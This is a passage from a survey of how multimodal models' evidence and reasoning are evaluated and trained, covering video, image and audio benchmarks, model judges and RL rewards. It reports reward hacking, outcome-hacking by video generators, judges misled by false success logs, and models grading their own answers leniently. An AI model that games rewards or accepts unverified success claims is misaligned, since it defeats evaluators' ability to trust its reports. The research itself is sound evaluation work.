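| Requirement | GPT-6.1 Sol | Gemini 3.8 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 33.0% | 26.2% |
| Also the right events | 12.0% | 8.5% |
| Also the right hands, tools and objects | 6.8% | 3.5% |
| Also the right causal links | 2.7% | 1.8% |

GPT-6.1 Sol reported the right events for about 36 percent of its correct answers and met every requirement for 8.3 percent. The 36 percent figure is the one to compare with a trace audit, because the 8.3 percent figure depends heavily on judgements about causes. Annotators marked no causal link for 82 percent of the questions, and a model passes those only if it reports none. Whether one action "enabled" another is often debatable, so some of these failures may be reasonable disagreements.

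Kim and colleagues also tested whether better evidence leads to better answers. They gave two open-weight models the video and the verified intervals as text. As a control, they supplied the same number of intervals, with the same lengths, from other parts of the video.

| Input | Qwen3.6-27B | GLM-4.6V-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Video only | 22.1% | 21.8% |
| Video and verified intervals | 24.8% | 25.4% |
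| Video and wrong intervals | 16.8% | 20.0% |
| All verified evidence in writing, no video | 10.3% | 10.1% |

The verified intervals raised accuracy by 2.7 and 3.6 points. The wrong intervals left it 8.1 and 5.5 points lower than the verified ones did, and below the score with no intervals. Both models evidently relied on the times they received, even when the video didn't support them. This reliance matters for any system in which one model selects the evidence and another answers from it.

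Even when given the right intervals, the two models still got about three quarters of the questions wrong. Adding verified boxes, roles and causal links produced no significant further gain. Results on other benchmarks are similar. Gemini 3.7 Flash gained 8 points on VideoZeroBench from marked intervals, and Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 7 points on CG-AV-Counting when Lu and colleagues cut the video down to the relevant stretch. Failure to find the relevant part of the video accounts for some of the wrong answers, but apparently only a minority.

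Tests with written hints may understate how much good evidence helps a model. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy rose from 17.0 to 41.2 percent when Meng and colleagues gave it only the marked segments, with the key regions cropped and enlarged. It scored 23.6 percent when they gave it the full video and the same locations in writing.

### Tasks that need every event and a count

Most of these questions need only a few supporting moments. *Conditional Multi-Event Temporal Grounding in Long-Form Video* (Zou, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2026) requires a model to list every event that meets a condition, with its start and end, and give the exact count. This is the closest counterpart in natural video to the list of wall contacts. One question is how often a player in a basketball game scores while a defender commits a foul. The model has to find the baskets and the fouls, then keep only the baskets that coincide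 with a foul.

The benchmark has 2,789 such queries about 600 videos, which average 34 minutes. The conditions can concern order, cause, simultaneity, a limited stretch of time, or a person's appearance or identity. For 510 queries, at least eight events qualify. Zou and colleagues score the count and the intervals separately, so an evaluator can see when a model gets the total right but identifies the wrong events.

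More than a quarter of the queries describe something plausible that never happens, and the correct response is an empty list. A model that always returned an empty list would get all of these right, so Zou and colleagues take the harmonic mean of the share of these queries for which the model returns nothing and the share of other queries for which it returns something. Always returning nothing gives 100 and 0 percent, for a score of zero. A model with 90 and 70 percent scores 79. Only 10 of the 730 rendered wall-contact clips offer a similar test.

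Annotating a complete list of events is harder than annotating a few pieces of evidence. A language model drafted the intervals, and Zou and colleagues note that the drafts often missed events or misplaced their boundaries. One annotator corrected each draft, a second checked the result, and a senior reviewer settled disagreements. People who work from a draft may still overlook events it left out, particularly in a half-hour video. If they do, a model that finds a missing event loses points as if it had invented the event.

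### Marked evidence compared with a program's log

Annotators mark only the moments they think are relevant to a question, whereas a renderer's log contains every event. Other moments may support the same answer equally well. Suppose a question asks why a baby cried, and the annotator marked the baby's fall. A later shot of a parent rubbing the baby's knee might also reveal the answer. A model that cites the later shot gets zero overlap with the marked evidence, even though the video supports its answer.

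NExT-GQA allows for this by letting annotators mark several stretches of video and scoring the stretch the model picks against the marked one it overlaps most. But only about 10 percent of the questions have more than one marked stretch, and annotators may not look for alternatives once they have found a good one.

To check whether a question can be answered without the marked events, Kim and colleagues black out all of them and ask InternVL3.5-38B the question three times. They drop the question if the model answers correctly every time, because either something else in the video reveals the answer or the model can guess it. They also drop questions that the model always answers correctly from the full video but never from the marked events alone, since the marks probably leave something out. These checks, together with a text-only test and human review, reduced 6,028 questions to 3,901.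 A stronger model might find evidence that InternVL3.5-38B missed, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that passing the checks doesn't guarantee that every marked event is necessary.

A failed match is therefore weaker evidence about a model in natural video than in a rendered clip. The model may have missed the event, drawn its boundaries differently, or relied on another moment that was equally good evidence. Questions that ask for every instance avoid the last possibility because they determine which events belong on the list. They are the best natural-video questions for a trace audit, provided the annotators found every instance.

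Natural video introduces this uncertainty, but it also has the clutter, camera movement and irregular timing that the rendered clips lack, so success on it is much better evidence that a model could search real recordings.

An evaluator should also be able to measure the uncertainty directly. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-Backed Video Question Answering*, had people mark supporting intervals and outline the relevant objects in videos from several collections. One of these is CLEVRER, the set of simulated collisions, so an evaluator could compare the human intervals with the recorded collision times. Collisions in a clean scene are easier to mark than events in a kitchen, so errors in natural video would be at least as large as any found in CLEVRER.

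## Still images, generated video and models used as judges

A photograph contains no sequence of events, but an answer about it can depend on several things in the picture. To say which object stands in front of the worker in the white helmet, for example, a model has to find the worker first, so an evaluator can ask it to point out both. The objects a model uses to reach its answer, and their positions in the picture, take the place of events and their times.

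### Objects in place of events

*Visual Reasoning Tracer* (Yuan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tests this with 304 questions about photographs. A model explains its answer step by step and gives a mask marking the exact pixels of each object it mentions. It also gives a mask for the object that answers the question.

A program pairs the model's masks one-to-one with the reference masks, choosing the pairing that maximizes total overlap. It calculates overlap as for time intervals, but with areas instead of lengths, and counts a pair if its overlap is above 0.5. The trace gets two scores. Logic quality is recall, the share of reference objects that the model found. Visual quality is the average overlap for the objects it found.

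| Model | Logic quality | Visual quality | Overlap for the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, with SAM 2 drawing the masks | 33.0 | 87.5 | 49.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, with SAM 2 drawing the masks | 14.7 | 91.7 | 51.7 |
| Sa2VA-Qwen3-4B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 39.4 |
| R-Sa2VA-Qwen3VL-4B, trained for this task | 66.3 | 87.3 | 59.5 |

Only Sa2VA scored zero on its reasoning in Yuan and colleagues' results, although they write that the existing models failed completely and scored zero. Gemini found a third of the objects leading to the answer. Qwen3-VL-8B located the answer slightly better than Gemini but found fewer than half as many of those objects.

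Visual quality leaves out every object the model missed, so a high score means little by itself. Logic quality doesn't penalize extra objects. If the reference trace contains a worker and a bottle, a model that marks those two along with a dog, a lamp and a door scores 100 percent, as would a model that marked everything in the picture. *Benchmarking Answer-Grounding Consistency in Remote Sensing Visual Question Answering* (2026) avoids this problem for aerial and satellite images by reporting precision and F1 as well as recall. It also scores whether the marked objects support the model's own answer, even if that answer is wrong, which helps to separate mistakes in finding objects from later mistakes.

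### Right answers with the wrong evidence, or none yet

In *Composition, Not Conversation*, Teja, Khan and colleagues (2026) wrote 300 questions about 93 scenes that separate into layers. One layer holds the background, and each of the others holds a single object in its original position, so stacking the layers restores the picture. For each question, annotators marked the layers that support the answer.

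In one test, models received the whole picture and all its layers together. They answered the question and listed the layers that supported their answer. The first row below is the average for eleven open-weight models with 3 to 32 billion parameters.

| Model | Right answer | Exactly the right layers | Both | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eleven open-weight models | 58.7% | 14.1% | 9.0% | 56.9% | 47.9% |
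| GPT-5.6 Luna | 71.9% | 46.8% | 34.8% | 92.7% | 72.9% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 88.3% | 52.1% | 47.4% | 97.1% | 76.9% |

The 9.0 percent reflects a strict rule under which one missing or extra layer fails the whole list. One question is what is in front of the worker in the white helmet and to the right of a man taking a selfie. The answer is a red bottle, and the marked layers are the bottle, the worker and the man. A model that listed only the bottle would fail, although many people would find that answer reasonable. Gemini's high precision and lower recall suggest that it often left out layers like the worker and the man.

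The open models' lists were still poor. They were exactly right for 14.1 percent of the questions, compared with about 9 percent for a random selection, since most of the scenes have three or four layers. The open models also cited layers that didn't exist, which neither proprietary model did. Some of these may be numbering errors, because the layers are numbered from zero and a model that counts from one would give every layer a number that is one too high.

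An exact list of layers was also almost no evidence that the answer was correct. If the two were independent, Gemini would have got both right on 46.0 percent of the questions (0.883 × 0.521), and it did so on 47.4 percent. For the open models, the expected figure was 8.3 percent and the observed figure was 9.0 percent.

Teja and colleagues also ran a test that doesn't rely on what a model cites. They asked the whole question first and then sent the layers over several turns. If a model gives the right answer before the supporting layers arrive, it can't have based that answer on them. On average, 39.3 percent of the open models' correct answers came this early. The share was 34.7 percent for GPT-5.6 Luna and 27.3 percent for Gemini 3.7 Flash.

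These figures cover only the conditions in which the question stayed whole and the layers kept their usual order. The open models averaged 36.2 percent when the researchers also split the question into parts, and 29.8 percent when they changed the order of the layers. Elsewhere, Teja and colleagues give an overall share of "nearly three in ten", which is too low to fit these three averages.

The result shows that the model could produce many of the correct answers without all the evidence, probably from what such scenes usually contain or from the layers it already had. An early answer doesn't prove that the model ignored the later evidence. The instructions asked for either an answer or a clarifying question at every turn, which encourages guessing, and a model could guess correctly and then use the later evidence to confirm the guess.

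The gap is smaller when models explain their answers in words. In *CrossPanel* (2026), a test on scientific figures, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite gave 190 correct answers, 24 of which (13 percent) had an explanation with an explicit error or incomplete support. An explanation can leave things out, so this is an easier test than listing every relevant layer. Checking the explanations still changed the ranking. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash gave about two more correct answers than GPT-5.4 mini, but about 13 fewer correct answers with a sound explanation.

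### Video that a model generates

A video generator can give its answer as a video. Given a picture of a maze, it might draw a red line that moves from the start to the exit. The frames show both the route and the result. No earlier footage exists to compare them with, so evaluators check the frames against the rules of the task.

*VIPER* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2025) does this for 309 tasks, including mazes, chess moves, Sudoku and rolling dice. It samples one frame per second from each video. A video passes only if at least one frame reaches the goal and every frame obeys the rules, such as not drawing the line through a wall.

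| Generator | Reached the goal | Reached the goal and obeyed the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Veo 3.1 | 56.1% | 20.3% |
| Sora 2 | 47.0% | 23.3% |

By these figures, 64 percent of the Veo videos that reached the goal broke a rule on the way, as did 50 percent of the Sora videos. The gap between scores based on the last frame alone and scores based on the whole video was even larger in a pilot study of 50 tasks that Li and colleagues picked because the process matters. Veo's score fell from 66 to 30 percent when the whole video was counted, and Sora's fell from 70 to 24 percent.

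Li and colleagues call this "outcome-hacking", but some failures have little to do with shortcuts. Generators usually make clips of a fixed length, and a chess move may take only a second or two. The generator often keeps changing the picture after completing the move, so the video fails despite containing a correct solution. Adding the rules to the prompt raised Veo's pass rate only from 20.3 to 22.7 percent, so their absence explains little of the gap.

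The pass rate also depends on how many frames the evaluator samples. With one frame every two seconds, Veo passed on 28.2 percent of the tasks and Sora on 28.0 percent. With two frames per second, the rates fell to 15.4 and 21.9 percent, and the gap between the generators grew from 0.2 to 6.5 points. Sampling more frames exposes brief violations that sparse sampling misses, but it also creates more chances for a false alarm. If an evaluator wrongly rejected 2 percent of good frames, independently of one another, a flawless video would fail 15 percent of the time with 8 frames and 28 percent with 16. Anyone who publishes a pass rate should also report the sampling rate, just as anyone who publishes a trace audit should report its tolerance.

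Checking frames one by one can also miss a skipped or reversed step, since every frame may look legal by itself. *VGI-Bench* (2026) describes videos that reach a plausible final state by altering the scene directly instead of following the procedure. To catch this, *From Evaluation to Enhancement* (2026) checks that the necessary milestones appear in the right order. *WorldReasonBench* (2026) scores the visible outcome and the process separately and reports the difference between the two scores.

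Some systems generate a video and then use it to answer a question. The survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) warns that a coherent but unfounded video can make the answer look well supported. Checking the answer against the generated frames would only show whether it is consistent with the model's own video.

### Sounds with known times

Sounds start and end at definite times, so a trace audit needs little change for audio. *When Sounds Turn Heads* (2026) compares the times five audio models give for a sound with annotated intervals. The score merges all of a model's intervals, and separately all the annotated ones, before measuring their overlap, so it measures how much of the sound's duration the model located but not whether it reported the right number of separate sounds.

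*When Vision Speaks for Sound* (2026) replaces a video's soundtrack with silence and asks a model what it can hear. The researchers know the soundtrack is silent without needing annotators, so any sound the model describes is invented. They also ask about the original video, because a model that always reported silence would otherwise get a perfect score.

### Judges that check a reply against a picture

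Evaluators often have neither a program's record nor human annotations of the picture or video a model describes, so many ask another model to judge whether the description is right.

*Journey Before Destination* (Uppaal, Htut and colleagues, 2025) uses such a judge on the written reasoning of image models. The judge first writes its own description of the image. It then splits the reasoning into steps, mostly single sentences, and labels each one as perception or reasoning. "The light is red" would be perception, and "so the car has to stop" would be reasoning. The judge checks only the perception sentences against the image, because a picture can't directly confirm or refute an inference. Uppaal and colleagues report the share of perception sentences that are wrong. They call the others "faithful", though they are measuring report accuracy.

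To test the judges, two members of the research team labelled 300 replies by hand. Claude 4 Sonnet agreed with them most closely on errors. Its correlation with their labels (1 is perfect agreement) was 0.93 for identifying perception sentences but only 0.69 for finding which of those sentences were wrong. On the science questions, the correlation for finding wrong sentences fell to 0.56.

Even 0.69 may overstate the agreement between the judge and people, because Uppaal and colleagues compared the number of errors in each reply, not which sentences were marked wrong. If people marked the second sentence as wrong and the judge marked the fifth, both counted one error, which the comparison treats as full agreement. Publishing the agreement sentence by sentence would show how often the judge finds the actual mistake.

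Agreement between two models used as judges is a poor substitute for agreement with people. Uppaal and colleagues used Claude 3.7 Sonnet to detect wrong sentences, and it matched Claude 4 Sonnet's labels with an F1 of 97.8 percent. F1 and correlation aren't directly comparable, but the two models, both from one developer, evidently agreed very closely on labels that people accepted much less consistently.

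A judge may also overlook the same details as the model it checks. ThinkLite-VL, a small reasoning model, answered 78.7 percent of the questions correctly on one collection of images, MMEvalPro, and 35.0 percent on another, MMVP. Yet the judge found errors in 13.4 percent of the model's perception sentences on MMEvalPro and only 8.4 percent on MMVP. Most of the MMVP mistakes may have come in the inferences, or the judge may have misread the images too, since MMVP consists of images chosen because vision models tend to misread them. The comparison with people used only MMEvalPro, so it doesn't show whether the judge misread the MMVP images.

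### Judges that have a reference

Judges are more accurate when they have something definite to compare a reply with. In VIPER, GPT-5 decides whether a generated video passes. Its decisions generally matched those of human experts more than 90 percent of the time when it had detailed criteria for each task, but only about 60 percent of the time without them. The criteria were based on the rules and a reference solution.

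Teja and colleagues gave their judges the easier job of deciding whether a model's final answer meant the same as the reference answer. A majority vote of eleven models matched the human verdict for 96.0 percent of 400 conversations, and the best single judge matched it for 92.5 percent. But the strictest judge accepted 40.4 percent of all the answers and the most lenient accepted 72.0 percent, so the choice of judge affected a score about as much as the choice of model being tested.

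All eleven models were also more lenient towards their own answers, by 2.6 points on average and by 12.9 points for the smallest model. The vote mostly cancels this for the open models. GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.7 Flash apparently graded their own answers, so their scores may be slightly too high.

When a video has no reference record of its events, a judge can write its own. In *Plan-and-Verify Video Reward Reasoning with Spatio-Temporal Scene Graph Grounding*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained a judge for generated videos that first lists the objects in the video and what happens between them, with start and end times. It then splits the prompt into separate claims and checks each one against the list and the video. This resembles a trace audit, and the list makes the judge's decisions easier to inspect. But any event the judge overlooks will also be missing from the list, so the list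 isn't an independent record of what happened.

### Logs of what a system attempted

Some systems make a video in several steps. A language model plans the shots, calls a video generator, and sends the result to a judge model, which checks whether it meets the request. The system logs these steps, and its designers may show the log to the judge so it can find where something went wrong.

*Don't Read the Log* (Xu, 2026) tested how this affects the judge. Xu generated clips from prompts with two events, such as a woman picking up a mug and then drinking from it. The second event happens in 50 of the clips and is missing from the other 59. Each judge received 16 frames per clip and decided whether the second event was visible. These are the shares of the 59 failed clips that the judges wrongly accepted (GPT-5.5 judged only 34 of them).

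| Judge | Frames only | Frames and a log reporting success | The same, told to use only the frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 17% | 78% | 63% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 19% | 90% | 54% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 7% | 83% | 41% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 12% | 14% | 12% |
| GPT-5.5 | 9% | 9% | 6% |

The log also led the Qwen judges to reject correct clips. When the log listed a different second event, Qwen3-VL-32B rejected all 50 correct clips, although it had accepted 82 percent of them from the frames alone. GPT-5.4 mini still accepted 90 percent. From the frames alone, GPT-5.4 mini judged about 93 percent of the clips correctly, compared with 88 or 89 percent for the Qwen models. That small lead can hardly explain why the log affected it so much less. Xu suggests that the models learned in training to rely on tool logs to different degrees.

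The log in this test included a false statement that a check had found all the requested events. Xu also tried a plainer log, with only the plan and a message that the generator had run successfully, on 36 of the failed clips. Qwen3-VL-8B still accepted 72 percent of them, compared with 14 percent from frames alone. Qwen3-VL-32B accepted 25 percent, compared with 8 percent. When Xu added the smaller model's verdict to the log, as a system might do if it used a small model for an early check, the larger model repeated many of the smaller model's mistakes and its acceptance rate rose to 69 percent.

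A success message in such a log means that the generator returned a file. It would be the same whether the woman drinks or only holds the mug, so it can't help a judge tell the two clips apart. The renderer's log for the bouncing ball is different because the program that writes it also draws the wall contacts. A generative model may not follow its prompt. Of 108 clips that Xu intended to show only the first event, 36 also showed the second.

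These errors matter more when the system uses the judge to decide what to redo. In a simulation that began with the 36 failed clips, the system could regenerate any clip that Qwen3-VL-8B rejected. The judge eventually accepted every clip, with or without access to the log, but only 28 percent of the clips contained the event when it had the log, compared with 86 percent when it had only the frames. Using frames alone tripled the cost per clip because the system was replacing the failures.

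Xu therefore recommends giving a judge only the evidence that can settle the question. The judge would see only the frames when deciding whether the woman drinks, and only the log when deciding whether the system wrote a plan before generating the clip. Subtitles need separate treatment because they are part of the frames. A subtitle claiming that the event happened raised Qwen3-VL-8B's false acceptance rate from 14 to 50 percent, and blurring the text brought it back to 14 percent.

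This separation is harder when a judge checks a model's reported events, because the judge has to read the report. An evaluator can still withhold the final answer and any claim that someone has already verified the events. The evaluator could also test the judge directly by pairing each rendered clip with a report that contains a few invented events, then using the program's record to count how many of them the judge accepts.

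## Training models on answers and on evidence

Developers can use a score to train a model as well as to evaluate it. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model writes several replies to each training question, often eight. A program usually gives each reply 1 point if its final answer matches the answer key and 0 if it doesn't. Training then makes high-scoring replies more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.

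The most common version, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), compares each reply only with the others for the same question. It subtracts the group's average score from each reply's score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight replies are correct, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct reply gets about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Each value applies to the whole reply, including the reasoning before the answer.

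Suppose both correct replies to the bouncing-ball question end with "four". One lists the four true hits, and the other lists two true hits and two invented ones. Both get 1.7, so training makes both more likely. A reward for the answer discourages bad reasoning only when the reasoning leads to a wrong answer.

### Higher accuracy, more contradictions

In *Prioritizing the Best*, Jia, Zhang and Jiang (2026) measured how this answer reward affects the written reasoning. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on questions about still images and tested it on 2,500 questions from five benchmarks. A judge model checked whether the reasoning in each reply led to the final answer. In one reply that the answer reward would accept, the reasoning derives X = −11 but the final answer is 10.

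Accuracy rose from 51 to 54 percent during training. The share of replies whose reasoning contradicted their answer rose from 6 percent at step 60 to 19 percent at step 140. Most of these replies had wrong answers, but contradictory replies with correct answers also rose, from 2 to 6 percent of all replies.

Jia and colleagues subtract that last share from accuracy and call the result reliability-conditioned accuracy. These are the results for the same base model before training and after training with four different rewards.

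| Reward | Accuracy | Correct but contradictory | Reliability-conditioned accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 49.0% | 1.7% | 47.3% |
| Answer only | 53.6% | 6.2% | 47.4% |
| Answer, plus a score for each step | 49.1% | 2.3% | 46.8% |
| Answer, plus a score for each reply | 53.8% | 1.5% | 52.3% |
| Answer, plus a ranking of the correct replies | 55.9% | 1.2% | 54.7% |

The answer reward raised accuracy by 4.6 points and the share of correct but contradictory replies by 4.5 points, so correct answers that the reasoning supported barely increased.

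The judge can't see the images, so it sometimes flags a reply wrongly, for example when the options are pictures and the text contains only their letters. These errors can't explain much of the increase, because the judge flagged only about 3 percent of the replies from the model trained with the ranking.

The size of the increase is less certain. Another run on the same training set ended with contradictions in 8 percent of replies instead of 19, and Jia and colleagues don't explain the difference. When they trained the model on GSM8K, the text-only arithmetic problems, contradictions fell from 5.0 to 3.4 percent, while accuracy on the image benchmarks still rose by almost three points. So an answer-only reward doesn't always make reasoning less consistent. Guessing may be part of the explanation. On multiple-choice questions, the trained model sometimes derived one value and then picked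 the nearest option, which can earn the reward. In an arithmetic problem with no options, a model rarely gets the right number without deriving it.

The ranking reward separates replies that the answer key treats as equal. A language model reads all the correct replies to a question and ranks them by their reasoning, with ties allowed. Each reply earns 1 point for every reply ranked below it and half a point for every tie. The program divides each reply's total by the number of other correct replies, then subtracts the average score. If A comes first, B and C tie and D comes last, their ranking rewards are 0.5, 0, 0 and −0.5. Adding the point for a correct answer gives 1.5, 1, 1 and 0.5. Even the worst correct reply scores higher than a wrong one, which gets 0.

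### Two ways to reward consistency

*Answer-Consistent Chain-of-Thought Reinforcement Learning for Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested a consistency reward on video as well as on images. In its method, ACRE, the model writes its reasoning and picks an option. It then receives the same video and its own reasoning, with the options reordered, and picks again. ACRE adds 1 point if both picks are correct, 0.9 if only one is, and 0.3 if the model picks the same wrong option twice.

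On MMVU, a benchmark of specialist video questions, a judge model rated the reasoning and answer as consistent in 82.3 percent of replies before reinforcement learning, 79.7 percent after training on answers alone, and 82.8 percent after training with ACRE. ACRE therefore avoided the drop but barely improved on the starting point. Average accuracy over three video benchmarks was 2.2 points higher with ACRE than with the answer reward alone. Most of that gain came from MMVU, which rose 4.8 points, while the other two rose 0.3 and 1.5. The researchers also used MMVU to compare reward values before choosing 0.9 and 0.3, so the average gain may be slightly overstated.

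ACRE did much better on its own shuffling test, where the model kept the same answer on 74.6 percent of MMVU questions, compared with 49.8 percent after training on answers alone. But a model can fail this test by following its reasoning too literally. If the reasoning ends with "the answer is (C)", C belongs to a different option after the shuffle. Before reinforcement learning, the model kept its answer on only 12.5 percent of questions from VideoMME, which has four options per question. Random picking would keep it on about 25 percent, so the model was probably copying the letter.

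*CORA* (Cao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) used a small text classifier to score consistency. The researchers trained and tested the classifier on about 90,000 replies that GPT-5 had labelled according to whether the reasoning led to the answer. It agreed with GPT-5 on 87 percent of the test replies. During training, CORA scales the consistency scores and the answer scores separately before combining them. When the researchers simply added the two, contradictions became rarer on most benchmarks but accuracy fell.

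With CORA, the share of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's replies that contained contradictions fell from 16.3 to 3.4 percent on PuzzleVQA, a test about visual patterns. Accuracy on that test hardly changed, going from 76.1 to 76.6 percent. On MathVision, a set of mathematics problems with pictures, accuracy rose from 13.0 to 17.0 percent.

The MathVision gain may come partly from more complete replies. In their main results, Cao and colleagues count only replies with a readable conclusion and answer, and report 15.8 percent inconsistency for the baseline. A separate breakdown gives 61 percent, which would make sense if roughly half of the baseline's replies lacked a readable conclusion or answer. A smaller model trained without CORA scored 19.0 percent on the same problems. CORA made the smallest model less accurate and less consistent on MathVision.

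### Consistent with the answer, not with the video

None of these consistency rewards compares the reasoning with the picture or video. Jia and colleagues' judge and CORA's classifier read only text. ACRE supplies the video again but scores only the two answers. A reply that lists hits at 3, 5, 14 and 17 seconds and answers "four" is consistent, even though nothing moved at 14 or 17 seconds.

In the MathVision breakdown, CORA raised the share of replies that were consistent but wrong from 30.2 to 53.8 percent. Its correct replies can also contain poor reasoning. In one example, the model had to judge whether a traffic cone or a trailer was closer to the camera. The baseline reasoned that the trailer was closer but correctly answered "traffic cone". After training with CORA, the model's reasoning matched the correct answer. But it noted that the cone looked smaller than the trailer and then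 gave the cone's size as one reason it was closer, even though looking smaller is not evidence that an object is closer.

### Rewarding matched evidence

To reward agreement with the video, developers need something to compare the report with. Huang and colleagues, the group behind the EG-VQA benchmark, used its marked events to train a model called EG-Reasoner. They started from Qwen2.5-VL-7B and used 8,949 questions about videos that don't appear in the test set. The reward for each reply is:

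reward = 0.1 × format + 0.3 × answer + 0.6 × evidence

The format score is 1 if the reply has the required parts, and the answer score is 1, 0.5 or 0. The evidence score is the sum of a strict score and a soft one. The strict score is the benchmark's F1, with its thresholds for times and descriptions. The soft score drops the thresholds and multiplies each pair's overlap by its similarity.

Suppose one marked event and one reported event have an overlap of 0.2 and a similarity of 0.7. With thresholds of 0.3 for overlap and 0.5 for similarity, the strict score is 0 and the soft score is 0.14. If the model improves the overlap to 0.4, the strict score rises to 1 and the soft score to 0.28. Each score can reach 1, so by this formula evidence can add up to 1.2 points, four times as much as a correct answer.

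The next table compares this reward with simpler training. Answer credit includes half credit for partly correct answers, and both F1 scores are averages over several thresholds.

| Training | Answer credit | F1, times only | F1, times and descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.0 | 13.9 | 3.3 |
| Imitating reference replies | 24.5 | 20.3 | 4.9 |
| Reward for format and answer | 36.2 | 15.8 | 4.2 |
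| The same, plus strict evidence score | 38.0 | 15.3 | 3.6 |
| The same, plus strict and soft evidence scores | 42.7 | 37.9 | 12.3 |

The answer reward improved the answers but barely improved the evidence. It made the evidence worse for VideoChat-R1, whose developers had already trained it to locate events. VideoChat-R1's answer credit rose from 32.2 to 40.3, while its F1 for times fell from 27.0 to 22.1.

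The strict score alone didn't help because early replies rarely passed both thresholds. When all eight replies get zero for evidence, GRPO can't distinguish them on evidence. The soft score rewards replies that come closer to passing.

EG-Reasoner's training reward includes the metric that the benchmark uses to score it, and the training and test questions come from the same process, so the model may have learned how EG-VQA's annotators divide and describe events. But it also improved on NExT-GQA, where different people marked the evidence. Without further training, it answered 78.7 percent of the questions correctly, compared with 72.7 percent for the original model. It answered correctly and with the right stretch of video 23.3 percent of the time, compared with 11.1 percent. This is good evidence that the model learned something about finding events that isn't specific to EG-VQA.

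It is less clear that better event detection improved the answers. Fully correct answers rose by 31 points on "what if" questions, which ask what would have happened if an event had been different, but by only 3 to 4 points on questions about what the video shows or the order of events. Better detection should have helped with those questions too. The model may have learned what sort of answer "what if" questions call for. It still needed the right video, since its answer credit fell to 6.8 when the researchers substituted an unrelated one.

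### A referee instead of annotations

Marking events takes a lot of work, so *SER* (Xia, Lai and colleagues, 2026) uses a model as a referee. Its training questions have reference answers but no marked evidence. The model being trained names an object, draws a box around it and gives a time. A program picks the frame closest to that time from those the model received, and sends it to the referee with a close-up of the box, the question and the correct answer. The referee grades how relevant the region is to the answer and how well the box fits the object. The reward is the product of the two grades, averaged over the first three claims in the reply.

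For events, this reward is a much weaker check than a trace audit. It drops if the stated time is far from the nearest supplied frame, but it doesn't compare the stated time with the time of a true event. A single frame of a ball beside a wall may not show whether the two touched. The reward also doesn't drop when the model leaves out an event, because it averages only over the claims the model makes.

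Even so, the trained model's evidence agreed better with human annotations that the reward never used. On V-STAR, a benchmark that asks what happened, when and where, its boxes overlapped the annotated ones by 30.7 percent on average, compared with 12.4 percent after training without the referee. Its time-interval overlap rose only from 26.3 to 27.9 percent, and answer accuracy from 60.0 to 61.6 percent.

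These gains depended on how much the referee's score counted. In two runs that gave the answer less weight than the final version did, doubling the weight of the referee's score reduced box overlap from 18.5 to 0.5 percent. Xia and colleagues liken this to reward hacking, in which a model learns to satisfy the scoring method without doing the intended task. They don't publish the referee's scores for these runs, so it isn't certain that the referee scored the bad boxes highly. The overlap is low enough that the model may have started writing coordinates in a different format.

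The referee's grades correlated fairly well with human ratings (r = 0.71 on 750 examples). That is encouraging for ordinary replies, but training pushes the model toward replies that score highly, including any that the referee overrates. To test for this, researchers would need people to rate replies from the end of training, especially from the run in which box overlap collapsed.

### Better evidence without better answers

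Kim and colleagues trained a model, SPARK-G, on their EgoSPARK questions. It found events much better than a comparable model but didn't answer questions better. They used supervised training on automatically labelled evidence, not reinforcement learning. SPARK-G first predicts the key events, the hands and objects involved, and the causal links, then answers from those predictions without access to the full video. The comparison model has the same base and training data but writes its evidence and answer in a single reply.

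| Model | F1 for key events | Answer accuracy | Correct answer and right events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison model, 2 billion parameters | 0.256 | 0.135 | 0.044 |
| SPARK-G, 2 billion parameters | 0.443 | 0.123 | 0.056 |
| SPARK-G, 9 billion parameters | 0.432 | 0.184 | 0.084 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.399 | 0.330 | 0.120 |

The first two models differ in accuracy by about 20 questions out of 1,639, which could easily be chance. SPARK-G clearly shows that better evidence doesn't necessarily improve answers, but a difference this small doesn't show that it harms them. The small SPARK-G model was even better than GPT-6.1 Sol at finding the key events, though it answered far fewer questions correctly.

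One reason is probably that the smaller SPARK-G model had trouble using the evidence. The larger model was no better at finding events but answered about 50% more questions correctly. SPARK-G also can't recover when it selects the wrong events, because it no longer has the rest of the video. Giving the answering stage both the full video and the predicted events would distinguish between these explanations.

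About 46 percent of SPARK-G's correct answers came with the right events, versus 33 percent for the comparison model. A developer who wants people to be able to check answers might value that improvement even with no gain in accuracy.

### Training on the audit score

No published model seems to have been trained on the score of a trace audit like Baskar and colleagues', so the effects of doing so are partly conjecture. The experiments above show that training can improve one score without improving another. Answer rewards raised accuracy without improving the reasoning or the evidence, and CORA's consistency reward reduced contradictions without ensuring that the reasoning was true. But training EG-Reasoner on one benchmark's marked events improved its evidence on another benchmark. All these experiments used open models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, and larger models may respond differently.

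A program's log has an advantage over a referee model here, because the wording of a reply cannot change the recorded time of a wall contact. But events in the rendered clips are evenly spaced, so a model could learn during training to fill in times between the start and end of the movement. A high F1 would then no longer be good evidence that the model had detected each event.

With irregular gaps, that shortcut would mostly fail, and training on the score would probably teach the model to detect events, at least in such clips. Evaluators should also keep some tasks and event patterns out of training. For instance, they could remove one hit from an otherwise regular sequence and check whether the model still reports it.

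Even a perfect score on such clips would show only that the report is accurate. EG-Reasoner's reward adds points for evidence to points for the answer, so a model can earn both by listing the right events and reaching the answer in some other way. Kim and colleagues likewise note that correctly predicting the marked evidence in their benchmark doesn't show that the model used it.

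## Whether the reported events produced the answer

Suppose a model lists wall contacts at 3, 5, 7 and 9 seconds and answers "four", and the times and the answer are all correct. Four conditions must hold before we can conclude that the model found four contacts and counted them. A trace audit directly measures only whether the times match.

| What has to be true | How it can fail |
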